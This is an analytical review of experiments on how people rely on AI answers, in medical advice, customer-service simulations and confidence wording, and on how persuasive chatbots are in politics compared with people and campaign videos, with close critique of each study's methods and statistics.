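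Finally, doctors learn about different kinds of error at different speeds. If the AI wrongly marks a healthy breast and the radiologist recalls the woman, further tests will usually reveal the mistake within weeks, but a cancer that both miss may not be found for two years. Doctors could therefore learn to ignore an AI's false alarms but still trust it when it marks nothing. Researchers could test this in a screening programme by having radiologists record their own reading of a random sample of mammograms before seeing the AI's.

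## From fixed recommendations to conversation with chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, the researcher chose the case and the participant received one recommendation about it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache decides what to ask and which symptoms to mention. The reply may be several fluent paragraphs in which one sentence is false and the rest are true. The person can then ask something else, act on part of the answer, or leave with a vague impression of it, and never has to accept or reject a recommendation. This makes overreliance harder to measure, and it means that people can do badly with a good AI system without overrelying on it.

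### What counts as overreliance in a conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between two options. A chatbot may argue for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one for several reasons. If the user accepts the reasons but picks the other option, it is unclear whether they relied on the chatbot. The switch fraction requires an initial answer and a recommendation, and the weight of advice requires numbers, but a conversation may contain none of these. The chatbot may also have influenced the user earlier through how it framed the problem.

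Some researchers avoid the difficulty by asking only true-or-false questions. For writing or programming, they could count how many of the chatbot's words or suggestions the user keeps, but this would not show whether the user was right to keep them. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome. A person overrelies if they rely on the model and don't achieve what they wanted. They underrely if they fail without the model when relying on it would have worked.

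Under the outcome-based definition, whether someone overrelied depends partly on luck. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with mild symptoms to wait a day, as a good doctor would, and one of them turns out to be seriously ill. By this definition, that person overrelied even though the advice was sound, while someone who followed terrible advice and recovered anyway did not. Comparing large, randomly assigned groups with and without the chatbot removes the effect of luck, but it shows only whether the chatbot helped on average, not who relied on it too much.

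Ibrahim and colleagues consider the objection that there is little evidence of widespread overreliance on language models. They reply that this is partly because researchers lack valid ways to measure it. That is fair, but poor measures could lead researchers to overestimate the rate of overreliance as easily as underestimate it.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote the medical scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath. Participants identified the likely condition and decided what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors,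 New Study Finds* (2026), while a control group used any source they liked.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that models that did well on standard tests without human users did much worse with people. People who used a model made no better decisions than the control group. Bean and colleagues go further in their own summary, saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

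The control group could search the internet, so this comparison doesn't measure human augmentation, the improvement over people working unaided. The models may well have been better than no help, but they were no better than what people would otherwise do. That is probably the more useful comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend them.

According to the university, participants often didn't know what information the model needed, small changes in a question produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad information that participants struggled to tell apart. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). These conversations show that such problems occur, but 30 is too few to show how much each contributed.

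A simple formula shows how the problems combine. Let *c* be the share of conversations in which the person mentions all the important facts. The model names the right condition with probability *m* if it has those facts and *m′* if it doesn't, and the person accepts a correct suggestion with probability *k*. If people never find the right condition by themselves, the share who end up with it is

$$k\,[\,cm + (1-c)m'\,]$$

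As an invented example, suppose that *m* is 95%, *m′* is 40%, *c* is 60% and *k* is 70%. A model that is right 95% of the time on complete descriptions would lead only 51% of people to the right condition. Even if everyone accepted every correct suggestion, the figure would be 73%. The usual reliance experiment measures only *k*, because the researcher, rather than the participant, gives the AI its information about the case.

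The participants also worked from written scenarios rather than their own symptoms. Real patients know more about how they feel and have more reason to be careful, but they may be frightened, and nobody has picked out the relevant facts for them. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

### Language models in place of users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test a chatbot by having another language model play the user. Bean and colleagues found that these simulations did not predict the problems that arose with real people.

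In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria took the customer's place in 18 shopping tasks, such as returning an order. GPT-4o played the shop's agent throughout. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate was 50% with those customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

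The two averages are close, but the success rates at each level differ. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. The researchers classified each task by its success rate in five simulated attempts, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on tasks that scored 60%. Simulated customers succeeded on about 68% of shopping tasks overall, so those tasks should do slightly better on a second try, if anything. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could make a large difference.

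The simulation also matched some groups of people less closely than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The same agent's success rate across all the shopping tasks also depended on which model played the customer. It was 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce an actual reliance experiment with simulated participants. In the original, known as Rel-A.I., 50 people saw questions on five subjects, each with the beginning of an AI's answer. The wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and participants chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up themselves. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose to rely on it,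 averaged over the five subjects:

| Certainty expressed | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 10% | 20% | 93% |
| Moderate | 54% | 13% | 14% | 93% |
| Weak | 9% | 0% | 1% | 77% |

A fourth model always chose to look the answer up. Wang and Hu also tried larger models, using the probabilities that each model assigned to the two choices. The model closest to the human rates was off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. These were all open models from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

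Some evidence supports the use of simulated users. *SimulatorArena*, as described in *MirrorBench* (2026), found that simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did for mathematics tutoring and document writing. But a ranking can be right even if every success rate behind it is wrong. Simulated users may therefore help researchers decide which designs to test on people, but researchers can't yet use them to estimate the rate of overreliance.

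### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People could learn when to rely on a chatbot by noticing its mistakes. One difficulty is that language models sometimes fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at things people find hard. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how people respond to it in an experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026).

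The 577 participants, all American adults, first saw an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool.

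Under this rule, someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average should bid 50 cents multiplied by the tool's chance of success. The bid therefore measures reliance without requiring anyone to accept or reject an answer. The last column shows what that person would bid if they expected the tool to keep the success rate they had seen:

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Bid matching the success rate |
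|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People relied less on the tool when they had seen more errors, as they did with the statistical models that Dietvorst and colleagues tested. However, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the matching bid fell by 20 cents. People also bid less than the matching bid in every group, which looks like underreliance. But they may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted that they could write good instructions, so the right bid for them could have been lower than the matching bid.

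Anthis and colleagues also predicted that errors on easy tasks would discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. They designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, nearly as large as the effect of seeing five errors instead of one, so they could easily have missed a smaller difference. Errors on easy tasks did significantly lower people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones.

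The researchers planted the errors and don't name the model behind the tool. The experiment extends an older finding to generative AI, but not to conversation. Participants also saw whether each diagram was right, whereas a false sentence in a chatbot's answer usually looks much like a true one, so users may not notice the errors that would otherwise reduce their reliance.

### How confident and how long an answer is

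People who can't check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. Each of 301 American participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns internally to its answer, which users don't normally see.

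In the first experiment, participants read the model's usual explanations. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

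The models' internal confidence was thus a much better guide to which answers were right than anything people could gather from the text. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but this result may not generalise, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence. As a result, the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is overconfident about such a model, but would be underconfident about one that is right 95% of the time. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't depend on overall accuracy in this way.

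In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the answer sounded and how long it was. People gave higher probabilities when the model wrote that it was "sure" than when it was "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Longer explanations also raised the probabilities people gave, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on the measure in the table with long explanations, and 57% with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

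Steyvers and colleagues then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. To do this, they selected responses from their existing data in which the two happened to match. With those responses, people were better at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they estimated the models' accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better trust calibration therefore doesn't always lead to better decisions, although it might have helped more if participants had been able to look things up.

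### Confident answers in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the Rel-A.I. method with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. The 45 people for each pair of languages each answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They again saw only the beginning of each AI answer.

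Separately, the researchers had GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 answer multiple-choice exam questions in each language and say how certain they were. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which made the fewest confident mistakes:

| Language | People relied on confident answers | Confident answers that were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
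| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the product the overreliance risk, but it is not an observed rate of following wrong answers. The two percentages come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. This assumption is reasonable when people see only the first few words, but someone who reads the whole answer may notice a mistake.

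The product also leaves out how often the model sounds confident. GPT-4o expressed strong certainty in 53% of its German answers but at most 41% of its Japanese ones. The risk from confident mistakes is therefore about 5.1% of all answers in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, which reverses the order of the two languages. This doesn't show that Japanese speakers are safer, because participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

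People often relied on confident answers in all four languages, but the exact rates are less dependable. The French rate in the table is 12 points lower than the English one, which may reflect who took part rather than the language. The English figure averages all three groups of participants, and the French speakers treated expressions of certainty much the same way in both languages. English rates also vary between studies. People relied on 87% of confident answers in the original Rel-A.I. experiment and 66% in this study.

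Rathi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied on plain statements even more than on statements that expressed certainty. Language models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, so most of what they write is probably closer to the confident answers in these experiments than to the hedged ones.

### What older research on advice can't predict

Some of these results agree with older research on persuasion and advice. Steyvers and colleagues point out that psychologists had already found longer messages more persuasive, even when the extra length added nothing meaningful. The effects of stated confidence and length may well apply to how people judge text in general. But the experiments on language models used one fixed answer per question, so they don't show how large these effects are after ten minutes of conversation.

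The problems that Bean and colleagues found do not arise in the standard judge-advisor experiment, because participants neither describe the case nor sort through a long answer. Patients face similar problems when they talk to a doctor, but doctors are trained to ask about what patients leave out.

All the named models whose answers people used or judged in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Seshadri and colleagues used newer models, but only to play the customer. UNN's *Oxford study warns of dangers of using AI for medical advice* quotes the doctor Bertalan Mesko predicting that newer chatbots designed for healthcare may do better. How much better would depend on what had improved. In the invented medical example, a model that was always right when it had the facts would lead 53% of people to the right condition, up from 51%. If the original model instead asked enough questions to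 raise its accuracy after an incomplete description from 40% to 80%, it would lead 62% of people to the right condition.

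## Political persuasion across issues, countries and models

Researchers have measured political persuasion by chatbots on hundreds of issues, in several countries and with models from most of the large developers. On average, the conversations moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for. The size of the effect and the features that seem to increase it have varied much more than its direction. The evidence on whether AI persuades better than people has changed since 2025.

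### Hundreds of issues in one study

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments. The participants were UK adults from the survey platform Prolific, and their conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The published total of 76,977 participants is the sum of the three samples, so anyone who took part in two experiments is counted twice.

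The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. The table shows how much this changed with different features of the model:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the main training, all models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| The same, only models with identical later training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| The same, only models that developers had trained further in their own ways | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) |
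| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that post-training (whatever developers do to a model after its main training on large amounts of text) and prompting are likely to matter more for persuasion in the near future than model size or personalisation. The two versions of GPT-4o support this, since they were about the same size but their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B does too. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose among its possible replies, making it at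 least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The conclusion about size applies only to the next step up from the largest models. Size mattered a lot over the whole range, because the models in the study differ more than 10,000-fold in computing, and 1.59 points for each tenfold increase adds up to more than 6 points. The result for personalisation is also limited. A chatbot learns about people from what they write during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing more about them beforehand.

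### Why many issues support a wider claim

Suppose a chatbot's true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 4 points. An experiment on one issue could have a million participants and still miss the average across issues by about 4 points, because that issue might be unusually easy or hard to argue. With 10 randomly chosen issues, the typical error from this source would fall to 1.3 points, and with 697 it would fall to 0.15. Likewise, researchers who test only one model can't tell whether their result applies to chatbots in general.

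The study's first experiment compared 13 models on just 10 issues, and the other 697 issues were added later. The finding about model size therefore depends heavily on those 10. The 19 models also come from only four families: nine are versions of Qwen, five of Llama, four of GPT and one of Grok.

The researchers took the larger set of issues from the polling company YouGov and from lists that GPT-4o generated, then removed unsuitable ones. The set covers a wide range of policy debates, but it isn't a random sample of them. They also removed YouGov topics about individual people, so the study provides little evidence on whether a chatbot can change which candidate someone prefers.

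### Candidates in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. On a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, the conversations shifted preferences by about 4 points among likely Trump voters in the United States and by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

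Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported the named candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival. Here a point means one more person in a hundred choosing the named candidate. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Country | Candidate | Increase in share choosing the candidate | 95% confidence interval |
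|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

All six effects are positive, so the sign generalised across the three elections, but the size did not. The American and Canadian intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A Canadian campaign that relied on the American result would have expected about a third or less of the effect measured in Canada.

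The smaller effect in the United States could have several causes, because the candidates, the dates and some of the chatbots' instructions differed along with the country. Americans may be harder to persuade, or the effect may have been smaller because most of them had held an opinion of Donald Trump for years. Three elections are too few to separate these explanations. Studying several elections in each country, including some with little-known candidates, would help.

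Another American result, on likelihood of voting, transferred less well to Canada and Poland. In the United States, chatbots that supported a participant's own candidate raised the participant's stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points, for Harris and Trump supporters alike. In Canada the estimates were 0.5 and 1.6 points, neither statistically significant. In Poland the estimate was 4.4 points for Trzaskowski's supporters, which was significant, and −2.0 for Nawrocki's, which was not. Many participants had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase.

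Participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Someone who doesn't know this might be less guarded, or might pay less attention. Together with the British experiments, these results cover four countries, all in Europe or North America.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding how to spend its money needs to know whether chatbots work better than the alternatives. Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those typical of video advertisements, but those advertisements were tested in other studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to talk to one of four chatbots, watch a 30- to 60-second campaign video, or watch something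 unrelated to politics.

The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they can't be compared directly with the average movement of 9 points in the British study.

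Chen and colleagues also planned to test a video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault displayed a blank page instead. They substituted a result from their own earlier study, in which a video had an effect of 9.7 points. Statistical adjustment for differences between the two samples reduced this to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The adjustment roughly doubled the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7, even though Chen and colleagues describe the differences between the samples as small.

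The claim that chatbots outperform campaign advertisements therefore rests on one randomised comparison with one video, plus a less certain comparison with another. People also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the videos. A typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words. This may not matter to a campaign if people are willing to have the conversation, but the experiment can't show that AI makes better arguments than the people who wrote the advertisement.

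In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four chatbots on both sides of the same two issues, with 6,157 participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The August ranking was similar, with Claude Sonnet 4 first and Grok 4 usually last. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's persuasive ability generalises across issues. Two issues are few for such a claim, but Grok was also weaker in the British results, where Grok-3 was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o.

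The side a chatbot argued for made more difference than the choice of chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2% of people when it argued for the two policies and 11.8% when it argued against them. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued against their existing view, so the first figure covers opponents of the policies and the second covers supporters. The opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the arguments for the policies may have been better.

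### Seven studies that found no difference

Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The literature search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7.

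Results varied between studies (I² = 76%). If the 12 estimates had about equal weight, the published figures imply a τ of roughly 0.11 and a 95% prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. A new study could therefore find a modest advantage for either side without contradicting the meta-analysis.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation with three moderators: the model, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None was significant on its own. A combined analysis of all three explained 81.93% of the heterogeneity, and the researchers suggest that these moderators are important influences on persuasion. They also warn that the analysis may overfit, meaning that it may reflect chance features of these particular studies.

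The warning deserves more weight than the 81.93%. Two of the moderators have three categories each, so the analysis estimates five differences and a baseline, which makes six numbers from 12 data points. The 12 points also aren't independent pieces of evidence about the moderators, because five of the seven studies contributed two estimates each. In the published list, every study has its own combination of model, format and subject:

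| Studies | Model | Format | Subject | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude | Conversation | Quiz | 1 |
| 1 | Claude | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| 1 | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| 1 | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| 1 | GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 1 |
| 1 | GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| 1 | GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | Single message | Politics | 2 |

Six numbers can fit the averages of seven studies almost perfectly, regardless of why the studies differ. If the studies had differed only because some had better human writers, the three moderators could still have appeared to explain most of the variation. The 81.93% mainly reflects the similarity between estimates from the same study.

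The individual results are no more dependable. Single messages were 0.49 worse than conversations in the combined analysis, but only 0.05 worse when Hölbling and colleagues examined format alone. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The combined analysis therefore has to subtract an estimate of the difference between politics and health, which comes largely from the GPT-3 studies. The analysis also makes GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Conversation may well help AI more than it helps people, but these 12 estimates can't establish that.

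### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders a much better chance of outperforming AI. Their experiments began in October 2025, five months after the meta-analysis's literature search ended. Participants discussed a statement about UK policy by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which.

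The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote, spent about eight hours of paid time preparing, and earned more if they did well against the AI. In the table, the effects are in points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a conversation about something other than politics:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
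| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The first four leads use the AI's average effect across all three experiments on attitudes, while the last uses the AI's effect in the same experiment as the coached debaters. By this stricter same-experiment comparison, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by an estimated 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

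The AI was more persuasive than people on all 10 issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. If the issues had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the AI would lead on at least 74% of similar ones. They were instead the issues the debaters expected to argue best, which should have favoured people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also divided participants in 14 ways, such as by demographic and political characteristics, and the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. These are not 49 independent results, because the same people appear in all 14 divisions, but they give no sign of a large group on whom people outperformed AI.

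The lead was 8.7 points among participants who were fairly opposed to the statement and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it, so a sample with more opponents would have produced a larger average lead.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that AI is no more persuasive than people, at least in text conversations. But the new results contradict the meta-analysis less than they seem to. If ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, a lead of 4.6 points is a g of 0.16, and the lead over ordinary online workers is a g of 0.29. Both fall within the rough prediction interval above. The models had improved, but the experiments also differed. Seven of the 12 older estimates came from single messages, while all the new ones came from conversations in which the AI was instructed to argue with facts. One of the newer study's models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Researchers would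 need to run the same experiment with old and new models to show how much of the change is due to progress in AI.

### Whether the number of facts explains the effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues proposed that chatbots persuade largely by filling a conversation with information. They used GPT-4o to count checkable claims, and found that instructions that produced more of these claims also produced more persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could have been anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

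These claims were associated with greater persuasion even when fewer of them were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%, while its persuasiveness rose. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since one model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

The later experiment provides a stronger test, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed. The AI's usual replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A constrained version of the AI wrote 55 words and waited about 92 seconds, and it no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The constraint also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about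 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much as those two ratings.

This supports the idea that the number of claims matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. Judging by the increase after coaching, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made about 12. In the 2025 study, choosing the most persuasive reply added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which would predict a gain of 0.35 points, but the observed gain was 2.32. Additional claims may have diminishing returns, and good persuaders evidently do other things that aren't captured by counting claims.

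Chen and colleagues found clearer exceptions. They gave their chatbots the same instructions to use facts that had worked best in the British study, and compared them with a plain request to persuade. The figures are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side:

| Model | Instructions to use facts | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 16.4 |
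| Grok 4 (August) | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

Chen and colleagues say that instructions to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so. The gains are small relative to their margins of error, so the evidence for the falls in the two GPT models is stronger. The earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had been most persuasive with these instructions, so instructions that helped one generation of OpenAI's models appear to have made the next less persuasive. The difference could also come from the two American issues or the way Chen and colleagues measured opinion. Either way, telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

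Their analysis of the conversations is consistent with this. The use of sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views, while suggestions to act, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. But this doesn't show that the suggestions persuaded people, because a chatbot may suggest a call after someone has already changed their mind.

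Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the effect on voting for Poilievre from 9.8 to 2.9 points, but made no significant difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues caution that forbidding facts may also make a model argue worse in other ways. There is good evidence that information often helps a chatbot persuade, but fairly poor evidence that the size of the effect is predictable.

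### What the interface contributes

The constrained AI still persuaded people as well as coached debaters did, and its effect was about twice that of ordinary online workers. Without the constraints, the AI's advantage over even the best human persuaders came from writing long replies almost instantly, which only helps where the interface allows it and people will read them.

The 2025 study had already found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages by the same models. These results and the experiment with constrained AI show that the same model can have quite different effects depending on how much it writes and whether people can reply.

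The later experiment also slowed the human persuaders by barring them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type before their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer with a file of ready-made paragraphs would be faster than the debaters were, and might be more persuasive. Speech would change the balance further. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters wrote, and an AI would need about two minutes to say what it usually wrote in a single reply. Few listeners would sit through that without interrupting. Voice may give AI other advantages, but these experiments showed its lead over expert persuaders only in typed conversation.

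## From survey answers to actions, later months and real campaigns

Almost every persuasion effect described so far is a change in ratings that paid participants gave minutes after a conversation. Campaigners want signatures, donations or votes, sometimes months later, from people who have no particular reason to talk to a chatbot.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, proportional representation and the treatment of pigs on farms. Most people then talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign, without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political,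 such as recycling. To sign, people had to open a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 in the second (March 2026). They also made people more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor instead of switching it to another charity, by 11.3 and 6.1 points. The evidence was weaker for a task in which people could click up to 100 times to earn the sponsor money. People who had the persuasive conversations clicked 2.3 more times on average, but this difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

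So the effect on at least some actions is in the same direction as the effect on opinions. The second experiment found a larger effect on signing. Better AI is one possible reason, since some of the models were newer, but the experiment also used different petitions and prompts designed to get people to act.

### Whether the most convincing chatbots collect the most signatures

Researchers who use ratings to compare models or prompts usually hope the ranking also holds for behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Neither correlation was significant, and the researchers conclude that findings about attitudes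 may generalise poorly to behaviour.

With so few conditions, these correlations are very imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* conditions is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, combining them narrows the interval to between −0.37 and 0.51. The data therefore make a close match between the two rankings unlikely, but are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

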